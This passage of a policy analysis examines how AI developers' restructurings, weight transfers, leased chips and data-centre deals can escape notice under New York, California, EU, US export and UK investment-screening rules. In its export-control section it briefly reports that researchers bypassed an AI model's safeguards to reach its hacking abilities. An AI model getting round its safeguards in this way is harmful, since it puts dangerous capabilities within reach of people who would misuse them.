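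In California, a large frontier developer that fails to publish a required document or follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department could recommend including companies that acquire a frontier model without training one, which would close a gap in the current definition if the legislature adopted the change.

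### The EU's providers

The EU's AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", which Article 3 defines as a person or body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. This definition fits a change of ownership better than the American ones because it depends on who offers the model as well as who made it. However, it does not treat affiliates as a single provider, and the provider can be hard to identify within a corporate group.

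Suppose Model Company trains a model, Parent owns the brand, and an Irish subsidiary signs the contracts with European customers. Model Company could be the provider because it developed the model, but so could Parent, which arguably had the model developed and offers it under its own trademark. The Irish subsidiary may be only a distributor. A group would normally declare one of the companies to be the provider, but the facts could support a different answer.

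If Model Company then assigned the weights to New Company, it would also be unclear when New Company became the provider. The Act defines placing a model on the market as *first* making it available in the EU. Because Europeans would have been using the model before the transfer, New Company could argue that Model Company had already placed it on the market. New Company would clearly become the provider of the next model it released under its own name.

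The European Commission, the EU's executive, published guidelines on these definitions in July 2025. They suggest that a company modifying someone else's model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, the threshold would be 2 × 10^25. The test was designed for companies that build on another developer's model, and a sister company that only receives the weights would not meet it.

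#### The two-week notification

Providers have extra duties if their models pose "systemic risk", which the EU AI Act presumes when training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. Developers plan large training runs in advance, so notice may be due before training ends. The provider must supply evidence that the model qualifies, and the Commission publishes a list of such models.

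This tells the Commission early on who is building a powerful model, but it does not keep that information up to date. A model meets the compute threshold only once, and a change of owner does not count as meeting it again. The wording of Article 52 leaves unclear whether New Company would have to file its own notification on becoming the provider. It might have to, because the article applies to "the relevant provider" and New Company would never have filed. But New Company could argue that no new notification is due because the Commission already knew about the model.

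No article of the EU AI Act expressly requires a provider of a general-purpose model to report that another company has replaced it. The Act does have a rule of this kind for high-risk AI systems, such as some of those used in hiring or education. Their providers must generally register in an EU database and keep their names, addresses and contact details up to date. A similar entry for each general-purpose model would show a change of provider, but might not show a transfer of weights if the provider stayed the same.

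#### The authorised representative

A provider based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative inside it, by written mandate, before placing a general-purpose model on the market. Some open-source models are exempt, but not those with systemic risk. The representative keeps the model's technical documentation and the provider's contact details for ten years, and supplies information on reasoned request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

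A representative would often notice a restructuring. Its mandate is with a particular company, so a new provider outside the EU would need its own mandate before placing its next model on the market. A European developer that moved its business to California would need a representative for the first time. But neither the provider nor the representative has to announce the appointment, and the AI Office sees the mandate only if it asks for a copy.

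The one exception is that a representative must end the mandate and immediately tell the AI Office why if it has reason to believe that the provider is breaking the Act. A restructuring that left nobody doing the required risk assessments could lead to such a report, but one that replaced a compliant provider with another would not.

#### Safety responsibility under the Code of Practice

Providers can voluntarily sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to models with systemic risk and covers responsibility for safety more directly than either American statute.

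Signatories commit to defining who is responsible for systemic risk "across all levels of the organisation". The Code divides the work into four roles: overseeing how the company manages the risk, owning the risk as a manager, supporting and monitoring the risk owners, and providing assurance, for example through internal audit. The people in these roles must have enough staff, money, information and compute. A signatory must describe how it allocates these responsibilities in its safety and security framework and keep the description up to date.

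If Parent took over release decisions from Model Company's safety committee, the framework's description of responsibility would be out of date, and Model Company would have to revise it. Each revision needs a version number, a date and a record of what changed and why. Model Company must give the AI Office access to the unredacted text within five business days of confirming the update.

The EU comes closest of the three jurisdictions to requiring notice when safety responsibility moves. An official receives the full text of the new framework within days, whereas New York and California give companies 30 days to post a version that may contain redactions. But the EU deadline runs from when the company confirms the new framework, not from the reorganisation. A signatory must update the framework "as appropriate", so a slow company could reorganise in March and confirm the new text in May.

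The word "organisation" may also allow some moves to go unreported. If the safety team transferred to a sister company but its managers kept the same roles, the signatory could claim that responsibility had stayed within the organisation. The signatory would still have to provide enough staff, but that duty, like the duty in the American laws to follow one's own framework, does not require a report.

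The Code is stricter about theft than the American laws. A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, including theft of the model's weights, within five days of becoming aware of it, whether or not anyone has been hurt. Selling the weights to an unrelated buyer would not be a breach, so it would not trigger this requirement.

The Code's separate chapter on transparency includes a documentation form that begins with the provider's legal name. Signatories must update the form when the information changes and keep earlier versions for ten years. The AI Office could request these versions to get a dated record of each change of provider. In 2025 xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign the Code.

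#### The AI Office's power to ask

The Commission can ask about a suspected restructuring without waiting for a notification. Article 91 lets it require a provider to hand over the documentation that the Act prescribes and any further information needed to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline. The AI Office could use such a request to find out which company held a model's weights, who could stop a release and whether either had changed, but only if it connected the questions to a duty under the Act.

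The Commission can fine a provider that ignores such a request or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The maximum fine is €15 million or, for companies with worldwide annual turnover above €500 million, 3% of that turnover. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026. Leaving aside the exchange rate, €15 million is about 41 times New York's penalty for a year without a renewed statement. However, New York can penalize a company for not disclosing a transfer, while the EU fine applies only after the company has been asked for information, unless its silence also breaches another duty.

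The table sets out the duties most likely to bring a restructuring to light.

| Law | Trigger | Timing | Recipient | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, section 1428 | A frontier model changes owner, or reported information changes materially | No number of days set | DIGIT | $1,000 a day plus unpaid costs; possibly up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| New York, safety framework | The developer materially modifies its framework | Within 30 days | The public, on the developer's website | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
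| California, safety framework | The developer materially modifies its framework | Within 30 days | The public, on the developer's website | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU, Article 52 | A model meets the systemic-risk condition, or the provider learns that it will | Within two weeks | The Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU, change of provider | No express duty | None | None | None |
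| EU, authorised representative | The representative ends its mandate because it believes the provider is breaking the Act | Immediately | The AI Office | No specific fine for the representative |
| EU, Code of Practice | A signatory confirms an update to its framework | Within five business days | The AI Office | None for breaching the Code itself; fines if the provider also breaches the Act |
| EU, Article 91 | The Commission requests information | By the date in the request | The Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

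## Chips, data centres and weights held by separate companies

Selling chips would trigger none of the duties in the table above. Some developers own few chips because they rent them from companies that exist only to own chips. One company may own the chips, another may run them, and a third may use them to train its models.

### How a special-purpose company buys chips

The financing usually works like this:

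1. An investment firm forms a special-purpose company.
2. Investors buy shares in it, and lenders supply the rest of the money, with the chips as collateral.
3. The company buys the chips and leases them to the developer, or to one of the developer's subsidiaries, for a fixed number of years.
4. The developer installs and runs the chips. Under a "triple-net" lease it also pays for insurance, taxes and upkeep, on top of the rent.
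5. The company repays its lenders out of the rent, and its shareholders keep what is left. If the rent stops, the lenders can take the chips.

*VCI Asset Holdings 2*, a summary from Apollo, the asset manager that led the lending, describes a deal of this kind from February 2026. Apollo and Valor Equity Partners, the firm behind xAI's chip leases, set up VCI Asset Holdings 2 LLC, which raised $3.5 billion of debt and $1.9 billion of equity. The company spent the $5.4 billion on chips and leased them for five years to SpaceX, which had just acquired xAI.

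The debt carries 7.375% interest, or about $258 million a year on the full amount, and falls due in February 2031, around the end of the lease. The rent would have to average about $1.08 billion a year to recover the purchase price by then, not counting interest or the resale value of the chips. Five-year-old AI chips may not sell for much, so the lenders are relying mainly on the tenant. According to Apollo, a guarantee from SpaceX supports the debt's investment-grade rating.

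Such deals are hard to count. In January 2026, Apollo's *GPU Lease Financing to Support xAI's Second Data Center* (2026) announced another $3.5 billion financing for a $5.4 billion purchase, for "a subsidiary of xAI Corp". The chip maker Nvidia was among the investors. LongPort's *PE giant Apollo provides $3 billion in financing to purchase NVIDIA chips* relays a report that Apollo made its first loan in November 2025 and was arranging a second, so these are probably two purchases with almost identical figures. Both may be instalments of a $20 billion plan that TechInformed described in October 2025. An official tracking xAI's compute through press releases could easily count them as one.

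Roytburg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk's best friend could make more than $100 billion* that CTC, an xAI subsidiary, leases chips from Valor under three leases. SpaceX records the leases as debt, now about $9 billion, because its auditor, PwC, concluded that CTC kept effective control of the chips, which made Valor a lender in substance.

Meta used a similar structure for a whole campus. Its Hyperion data centre in Louisiana belongs to a $27 billion joint venture, in which funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own 80% and Meta owns 20%. The funds put in $7 billion in cash, and Meta received $3 billion after contributing land and unfinished buildings, according to Converge Digest. Meta rents the campus back on four-year leases that it can extend, and has promised the venture a capped payment, under certain conditions, if it leaves within the first 16 years of operations. Although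 investors own most of the campus, Meta still manages the development and the property, according to Data Center Frontier's *Meta’s $27B Hyperion Campus*.

These structures are spreading. Fortune (2025) reported that the asset manager BlackRock bought more than $3 billion of the Louisiana venture's bonds. Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia and six Wall Street firms presented plans in August 2026 for special-purpose entities that could each borrow tens of billions of dollars at a time against compute and lease it out. Google and the investment firm Blackstone have launched Crux AI, a separate company that will operate data centres filled with Google's chips. iXBT's *Google и Blackstone запустили Crux AI* reported that the company expects its first 500 megawatts of capacity in 2027.

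### xAI as a landlord

xAI's group also rents compute out, to two of its competitors. SpaceX signed agreements with Anthropic on 3 May 2026 covering capacity at both Colossus sites. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side can leave on 90 days' notice, according to the passage of SpaceX's filing that Willison (2026) quotes. SpaceX was training its own Grok 5 model at Colossus II at the time. Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, puts Anthropic's share at 300 megawatts, or about 220,000 chips.

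Google's agreement followed on 5 June. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026) reported that Google will pay $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029, about $30 billion in all. In return, Google gets roughly 110,000 Nvidia chips. After 31 December 2026, either party can end the contract on 90 days' notice.

The public learned these terms because SpaceX was about to sell shares. According to *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors, 2026), the company disclosed the Google agreement in a prospectus supplement on the day it signed.

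### Ownership, operation and use

The table separates the three roles in these deals.

| Deal | Legal owner | Operator | Who runs workloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valor's chip leases | Valor's special-purpose companies | xAI | xAI, or customers it rents to |
| Meta's Louisiana campus | The joint venture, for the site; the chips may have another owner | Meta | Meta |
| Colossus capacity for Anthropic | SpaceX's group or its lessors | SpaceX's group | Anthropic |
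| Colossus capacity for Google | SpaceX's group or its lessors | SpaceX's group | Google |

For safety, the right to run workloads matters most, because it determines who can train a powerful model or run many copies of one. Anthropic gained the use of 300 megawatts of capacity without buying any chips, so a register of chip owners would have shown no change. The 90-day exit clauses could let the same capacity pass to a different developer within months.

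The operator's identity also matters because the operator can cut off a customer and guards the building where the customer's weights may be stored. If Anthropic runs its Claude models at Colossus, copies of the models' weights are on machines in a competitor's data centre. Google keeps ownership of its models under its contract, according to Verdict. That would help Google sue over a stolen copy, but it does not physically protect the weights.

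Legal ownership of the chips matters least from day to day, but it becomes important when a tenant defaults or a lease ends, because the owner or its lenders can then offer the chips to somebody else. If an authority could require only one kind of notice about compute, the best choice would be notice of changes in who may run large workloads.

### The proposal for quarterly reports

The US government once planned to collect much of this information. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, proposed that large AI developers and owners of large computing clusters report to it regularly. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had directed the department to gather such information. The law firm Wilson Sonsini described two triggers:

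- training an AI model with more than 10^26 operations;
- "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster with fast internal networking and a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second.

An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs roughly 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so about 100,000 of them would reach the second threshold. Commerce estimated that at most 15 companies would meet either test.

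A company that met a test, or planned to within six months, would have had to notify BIS by email. It would then have had 30 days to answer a questionnaire on matters such as cluster ownership, cybersecurity, safety testing and "controls on ownership and possession of model weights". After that it would have reported changes every quarter. A company that stopped all covered activities would have had to keep confirming this for seven more quarters.

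The BIS proposal would have worked fairly well for compute, although BIS did not design it for restructurings. Suppose the hypothetical Chip Company planned to transfer a 120,000-chip cluster to a sister company. The sister would have had to notify BIS, possibly months before the transfer, because it planned to acquire a covered cluster. Chip Company would have reported the change in its next quarterly filing and stayed in contact with BIS for nearly two years afterwards. The wording that Wilson Sonsini summarised had no exception for intragroup transfers.

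Special-purpose companies would have made it less clear who had to report. If two of them each owned half of the 120,000 chips, neither would clearly have acquired a cluster above the threshold. The operator that connected the machines would probably have had to report, because it would have come to possess such a cluster. A customer in Anthropic's position, which uses a cluster over the internet, might not possess it. It would have had to report its large training runs, but not necessarily a lease used to serve a finished model.

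President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, including the instruction that had led to the proposal. BIS is not known to have adopted the proposal. Commerce had already sent a mandatory survey to major developers and compute providers in January 2024, so it should have one set of answers, now more than two years old.

Nothing equivalent has replaced the proposal for compute inside the United States. The nearest federal duty applies to chips abroad. A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Recipients with US headquarters are exempt but must report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). An American developer could therefore have to file monthly reports on its chips in Malaysia but not on those in the United States.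 Malaysia also plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

### When moving weights counts as an export

Export rules apply when something crosses a border or reaches a foreign person. A change of legal owner alone does not trigger them. The answers in the table are interpretations of how the usual US definitions apply to a developer's weights. An export needs a licence only if a rule controls the item, its destination or its recipient.

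| Model Company, in the United States... | Is it an export? |
|---|---|
| assigns its weights to an Irish sister company but keeps the files on a US server that nobody abroad can open | Probably not |
| keeps ownership but copies the weights to the Irish company's server | Yes |
| gives a copy to a foreign engineer at its US office | Generally yes, if the weights count as controlled technology |
| lets the Irish company use the model over the internet | Traditionally not, but the government's position changed in June 2026 |
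| assigns and copies the weights to another US company with only American staff | No |

Likewise, signing a licence to use the weights does not export them, but sending the files does. Having the same ultimate owner generally does not affect whether a transfer between companies is an export, but it can affect whether an exception applies.

In January 2025, the Biden administration published the first US controls on exporting weights as part of a broader regulation on chips, the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, the controls applied to closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights, above a compute threshold that also appeared in Biden's executive order. Under the rule's exceptions, a US group might not have needed a licence to send weights to a subsidiary in an allied country.

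The weight controls never had practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before some compliance duties were due to begin, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it (Thompson Hine, 2025). A draft of new chip export rules followed, but the administration withdrew it in March 2026, and a former official told Freifeld (2026) that the reason was probably disagreement among officials. The rule of November 2026 repealed the weight controls, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Its main new controls are on chips and remote access to them.

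#### The June 2026 letters

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence for any export of its Mythos and Fable models, including to its own foreign employees in the United States. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter followed reports that researchers had bypassed the models' safeguards and gained access to their hacking abilities. Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. A second letter on 26 June exempted its foreign employees and some trusted partners from this requirement for Mythos 5, but did not address exemptions for Fable 5.

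Mayer Brown doubts parts of the letter's legal basis. Commerce had not previously treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The letter also treated use over the internet as an export, although three BIS opinions from 2009 to 2014 had concluded that such use of cloud software was not an export. A bill in Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests some legislators think it lacks that power now. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada has sued to overturn the letter.

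While such a letter is in force, it gives the government strong control over cross-border restructurings. Anthropic could not have sent Mythos's weights to a foreign subsidiary without the government's prior consent. But the letter was addressed to Anthropic. If a developer in that position assigned its weights to an American sister company, there would be no export, and the sister company could argue that it had never been told it needed an export licence. Doing this deliberately would risk breaking the rules against evasion, and Commerce could send the sister company a letter too, if it knew about the transfer.

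### Rules that follow ownership

The US keeps lists of foreign companies to which exporters may not send certain goods without a licence. Until recently, a listed company's subsidiary could avoid the restrictions if it was a separate legal entity and not itself listed. In September 2025 BIS adopted the Affiliates Rule, also known as the 50% rule, which extends the restrictions to foreign companies in which listed parties directly or indirectly own at least 50%.

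Exporters must add together the stakes that listed companies hold. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) gives the example of two listed companies whose stakes of 30% and 20% together reach the threshold. If a listed company owns half of company A, and A owns half of company B, the rule also covers B, although the listed company's economic share of B is only a quarter.

But the rule depends on ownership, not control. A listed company could cut its stake in a subsidiary from 60% to 49% and keep its board seats, and the subsidiary would no longer be covered automatically. The subsidiary would not have to report the change to BIS under this rule. Exporters have to find out who owns their customers, and Axios' *How a wonky Commerce rule could disrupt AI companies* reports that some critics said "chasing ownership records" would slow American firms down.

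BIS suspended the rule for a year in November 2025 and has since extended the suspension through 10 January 2027, in line with the US-China trade truce. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes that this is not a repeal and that exporters must still examine ownership under their existing duties. Whether the rule takes effect in January 2027 may depend on diplomacy.

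The November 2026 chip rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre that will provide more than the equivalent of about 750 H100s of compute to a company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China or another restricted country. If a data centre starts providing such a service later, with chips already in use, the party responsible needs BIS's authorisation then, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

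A merger could therefore affect a data centre that took no part in it. Suppose a Singaporean start-up rents 1,000 H100s in Malaysia, and a company from Shanghai buys the start-up. The chips have not moved and the user is the same, but the data centre's operator now appears to need authorisation. This is one of the few compute rules that a change of control can trigger, but it is meant to restrict China's access to chips, not to track safety responsibility.

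### Who owns the owner

All of these rules depend on someone being able to trace ownership, which project companies and confidentiality agreements can make difficult. According to the investment writer findvalue23 in *Study*, Meta and Blue Owl's funds own a company called Beignet, which owns another called Laidley, which will own the site of Meta's Louisiana campus. A neighbour could not tell from either name who will use the data centre, though Meta announced the venture itself.

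Data-centre developers also often ask local officials to sign confidentiality agreements before revealing who the tenant will be. They have ordinary reasons for this, such as keeping landowners from raising their prices. These agreements generally cannot excuse a company from a statutory reporting duty, but where no such duty exists, they can stop officials from volunteering the information to a regulator.

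Registers of beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control companies, are of limited help because governments have narrowed them. The Corporate Transparency Act required most small American companies to report their beneficial owners to the US Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, leaving only some foreign ones. VCI Asset Holdings 2, which Apollo lists as domiciled in the United States, should therefore have nothing to report under that law. New York's new list of owners would not reveal who owns it either, because the list covers the developer and not the companies it leases from.

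The EU's Court of Justice ruled in November 2022 that opening beneficial ownership registers to the general public violated privacy rights. A 2024 directive gives access to various public authorities and to people with a legitimate interest, including journalists who investigate financial crime. Legislators wrote the directive with money laundering in mind, so an AI regulator may not qualify for direct access.

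The loss is smaller for AI restructurings than it first appears. A beneficial-ownership register names the people at the top of a group, so neither it nor an ordinary company register would change if Model Company assigned its weights to a sister company. The beneficial-ownership register would help more with a sale to an outside buyer or a chip company with unknown investors.

Lenders' records may be more useful for compute because, unlike a register of owners, they cover assets. In most US states, a lender that takes chips as collateral files a public notice naming the borrower and describing the collateral, so that other creditors know about its claim. But the description can be as vague as "all assets", and a group that buys chips with its own cash may not appear in these filings.

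### Reports from data-centre operators

An authority could also ask the companies that supply the compute. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that compute providers keep records, verify what customers do and, in some cases, cut off those who break the rules. It compares these duties to those of banks, which must check customers' identities and keep records to prevent money laundering.

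Providers already have much of the necessary information. Heim and colleagues expect that a provider could use bills and basic technical data to tell whether a customer is training a large model or running a finished one, and to estimate how much compute it has used. The provider would need access to the customer's code and data to tell what data the customer used or whether a particular safety test took place. Methods that would let customers prove such facts without revealing secrets need more research.

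Export policy already encourages providers to screen their customers. In May 2025 BIS told data-centre operators that it expected them to do so, according to Mondaq's *US Commerce Department Announces New Export Compliance Expectations Related To Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Under the November 2026 rule, exporters are expected to keep records showing whether a foreign data centre checks who owns or controls its customers. Katten warns that if the data centre refuses to supply this information, the exporter is presumed to know of a prohibited use. The obstacles to extending similar checks to large customers in the United States would be mainly legal and financial rather than technical.

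Providers, though, would notice some restructurings and miss others. SpaceX could easily have reported Anthropic's arrival at Colossus or its departure. A provider might also notice that a different company had started paying the bill. But if Model Company assigned its weights to New Company and kept its own cloud account, the provider would see the same customer running the same machines. Nor would it see the safety team move to another employer, since that could happen without changing the workload.

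Heim and colleagues discuss several objections to their proposal. Customers might disguise their workloads or move to countries with looser rules, and governments abroad may not want American cloud companies reporting on their public bodies. Their answer to relocation is international coordination, which is sensible but would take time. Worries about privacy and cost are easier to answer, because a provider would need to report on only the few very large customers at the frontier.

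Independence is harder to secure because many leading developers own their data centres or work closely with the firms that do. Heim and colleagues want the duties to cover in-house providers too, so that a developer cannot avoid them by not counting itself as a customer. That closes the loophole, but if Chip Company reports on its sister Model Company, Parent controls both companies' reports, which makes them less likely to expose a transfer that Parent wants to hide.

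An outside provider also has mixed motives. SpaceX competes with Anthropic and Google, so mandatory reports could give it a reason to collect more information about their work than billing requires. It also expects about $2.2 billion a month from the two companies at full rates, so it has a reason not to upset them by filing a report that the law leaves to its discretion. Providers would have less to decide if a rule fixed the trigger in advance, such as any new customer above a set amount of compute or any change in the legal entity behind an existing customer. An authority could then compare the provider's report with the developer's own.

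## Investment screening and merger notices

British law voids the purchase of certain AI companies if the buyer completes it without government approval, even when the buyer and seller belong to the same group. EU and US merger rules generally do not cover transfers within a group, because they apply to changes in who ultimately controls a business. Merger authorities have also had trouble with deals in which a large company gains an AI developer's technology or staff without buying the developer.

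### Approval under the UK's National Security and Investment Act

Since January 2022, buyers have needed the UK government's approval before taking certain stakes in companies that do specified work in Britain. The UK Government's *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* list the 17 areas of the economy this work can fall within, including AI, computing hardware and data infrastructure. The AI category currently covers companies that research or develop AI for advanced robotics, cyber security, or identifying or tracking people, objects or events. A developer of general-purpose models would very probably be working on at least one of these.

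According to Mondaq's *The National Security And Investment Act 2021*, a buyer needs approval when its shares or votes rise above 25%, rise above 50% or reach 75%, or when it gains enough votes to pass or block any class of resolution. The target's size does not matter. A buyer that completes the deal without approval faces a penalty of up to £10 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and individuals can face up to five years in prison.

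Officials first check that a notification is complete, which took a median of 11 working days for mandatory notifications in 2025-26. The government then has 30 working days to clear the deal or "call it in" for a full national security assessment. That assessment lasts another 30 working days and can be extended by 45 more, or longer if the buyer agrees. Mondaq advises companies to allow eight to ten weeks for a straightforward case. By comparison, OpenAI's nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice.

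#### Transfers between sister companies

Whether the Act applies depends on which company acquires the shares, so it can apply even if the ultimate owner stays the same. In the invented group, if Parent puts a new holding company between itself and Model Company, the holding company's stake goes from nothing to 100%. If Model Company does listed AI work in Britain, Parent needs approval before making this change.

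The government can call in a purchase of assets, including land, equipment and valuable information such as software and trade secrets, but the buyer of an asset does not have to notify the government. Model weights fit the description of valuable information well. The table's entries are interpretations of the Act, and they assume that Model Company does listed AI work in Britain and that the assets are used there.

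| Move | Mandatory notification | Possible call-in |
|---|---|---|
| Parent puts Model Company under a new holding company | Yes | Yes |
| Model Company assigns its weights to New Company | No | Yes |
| Model Company licenses its weights to another firm | No | Yes |
| Chip Company sells its chips but not its shares | No | Yes |
| The safety team moves to a sister company | No | Probably not, unless assets move with it |

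The Act therefore requires notice when the company's shares change hands, but not when the model itself is transferred. A group could assign the weights to another subsidiary without transferring any shares, and it would not have to notify the government.

The government can attach a notification duty to a licence when it approves the deal. The Norwegian company Lace Lithography recently took a licence to University of Birmingham patent applications and know-how for making advanced semiconductors. The government approved the deal on condition that it be told about the exercise of rights under the licence, according to Mondaq's *Q4 2026* (2026). A similar condition on a licence of model weights could require the licensee to give notice before copying them to another company. But the government could impose it only after learning of the licence and identifying a national security risk.

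#### How many notices, and how many reviews

The government received 1,324 notifications in the year to March 2026. According to Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026), 1,135 were mandatory, 147 were voluntary and 42 were retrospective. A retrospective application asks the government to validate a deal that the parties completed without the required approval. There was one retrospective application for every 27 mandatory notifications, and this counts only parties that discovered their mistake and reported it.

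Officials finished an initial review of 1,220 notifications that year. They called in 4.4% and cleared the rest without further action, according to the Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026). The government made nine final orders. One blocked a deal and the other eight imposed conditions. RUSI's *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict* found that the share called in had barely changed in three years.

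The 4.4% amounts to 54 deals. Bristows' *NSIA report no 5* says the government also called in six deals that nobody had notified, after monitoring the market. Officials can therefore find unreported deals, but market monitoring is unlikely to reveal an assignment of model weights between two subsidiaries.

When officials find a deal, they can act long after it closes. They usually must act within five years of completion and six months of learning about the deal, but the five-year limit does not apply if the buyer skipped mandatory approval. In 2026 the government imposed conditions on a Chinese company's purchase of the classified-advertising site Gumtree, years after completion. Travers Smith's *UK National Security and Investment Act* (2026) reported that the conditions included a data security committee inside Gumtree. The concern was access to British users' data, but ministers could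 in principle use the same power to require an AI developer's new owner to preserve a safety committee, if national security justified it.

### The proposed exemption for internal reorganisations

In July 2025 the UK government said it would stop requiring notification of "certain types of internal reorganisations". In *National security powers to be updated to reduce the burden on businesses*, it argued that these transactions rarely warrant investigation and that exempting them would let officials concentrate on riskier deals.

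Companies have a reasonable complaint about the present rule. A group that wants to tidy up its structure has to collect information for the form and then wait, which delays even simple cases by a few weeks, according to Cripps' *Why that group restructuring might not be as straightforward as you think*. If it forgets to notify, the transfer is void, and later transactions that depend on it may be in doubt too. Ashfords' *UK National Security and Investment Act 2021* argues that the reforms do not go far enough, particularly on internal reorganisations.

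There has been little public argument against the exemption, perhaps because, as Taylor Wessing (2026) noted, the government never formally consulted on it. But there is a case for keeping notification for AI developers. An internal reorganisation can place a developer under a holding company in another country, where British courts have less power over it. It can also prepare a business for sale, as Manus's move to Singapore did, whether or not anyone intended that at the time. Approval for the eventual sale would still be mandatory if the company was doing listed work in Britain by then, but it might not be if the group had already moved that work abroad.

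The government's best answer is that the exemption would remove only the duty to notify and leave its power to call in a deal. But officials can use that power only if they hear about the reorganisation some other way. The low call-in rate doesn't show that notices are useless either, because a notice that nobody investigates can still tell a supervisor which company is now responsible. The investment screening system was not designed to keep such a record, and requiring prior consent is a burdensome way to get one. An exemption that still required a short notice after the reorganisation would remove most of the delay and preserve the information.

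Cripps does not expect a blanket exemption, and Mondaq describes a targeted one for "genuine" reorganisations within a group. The effect of that exemption depends largely on how the government defines "genuine". For example, an exemption limited to groups whose companies are all British would still require notification of the moves most likely to put a developer beyond regulators' reach.

The government has repeated the promise, but as of the start of December 2026 it is not known to have put the necessary regulations before Parliament. Groups must keep notifying until it does. Under the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, responsibility for the system has passed from the Cabinet Office to the business department.

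#### Changes to the AI and data-centre categories

In March 2026 the UK government said that separate reforms would confine most of the AI category to companies that create or modify AI systems, leaving out those that only use them. The UK Government's *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026) gives the details. Some respondents had asked for a threshold based on computing power. Others wanted the testing part of the definition limited to sensitive work, such as safety and security testing of frontier models.

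The government promised to reconsider which kinds of testing to include. If it adopts something like the second suggestion, a company that tests frontier models for safety could be covered in its own right. A developer that moved its safety testers into a British subsidiary and then sold it would need approval for the sale. This would be one of the few rules anywhere requiring notice of a transfer of safety work, although it would not apply if the testers simply changed employers.

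The reforms would also cover every data centre operated by a third party, however small. The government rejected a minimum size because small sites can be critical and one group could buy many of them. If Chip Company runs a British data centre for outside customers, it might therefore need approval for a change in its own shareholders. It would still not have to report when a different developer started renting the chips.

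### Article 14 of the EU's Digital Markets Act

EU merger control normally depends on turnover. Under the main test, the companies must together have worldwide turnover above €5 billion, and at least two of them must each have more than €250 million in the EU. A young AI company may be very valuable and still have turnover far below these thresholds.

Article 14 of the Digital Markets Act gives the European Commission notice of some of the deals this test misses. It applies to "gatekeepers", the large platforms that the Commission has designated under the Act. By the end of 2024 there were seven: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. A gatekeeper must tell the Commission about any planned merger or acquisition of control if the target provides digital services or enables the collection of data, whatever the parties' turnover. The information then travels as follows:

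1. After signing the agreement and before completing the deal, the gatekeeper sends the Commission a summary. It covers the parties, their turnover and activities, the value of the deal, the reasons for it and the member states concerned.
2. The Commission passes the information to the national competition authorities.
3. A national authority can use it to ask the Commission to review the deal under Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation.
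4. Once a year the Commission publishes a list of the acquisitions it has been told about, leaving out business secrets.

The company has to carry out only the first step, and the authorities handle the rest. A gatekeeper that fails to report, or gives misleading information, risks a fine of up to 1% of its worldwide turnover. For a company with turnover of €200 billion, the maximum fine is €2 billion, compared with New York's $1,000 a day.

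Article 14's main weakness is that it sets no minimum period between notice and completion. The article appears to have required Meta to give notice of its purchase of Manus, because Meta is a gatekeeper and Manus sells a digital service. But Meta closed the deal within days of announcing it. A notice sent on the morning of completion would have satisfied the wording and left national authorities no time to act before the deal closed.

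The EU's Court of Justice weakened the third step in September 2024, when it ruled on the biotechnology company Illumina's purchase of Grail. The court held that a national authority cannot refer a deal to the Commission if it lacks the power to review that deal under its own law. Some countries have responded by letting their authorities call in deals below the usual thresholds. Italy used such a power in 2024 to refer Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, whose software divides AI chips among computing jobs, and the Commission cleared the deal. Article 14 did not apply because Nvidia was not a gatekeeper. An authority without call-in powers may now receive an Article 14 notice about a deal that it cannot review or refer.

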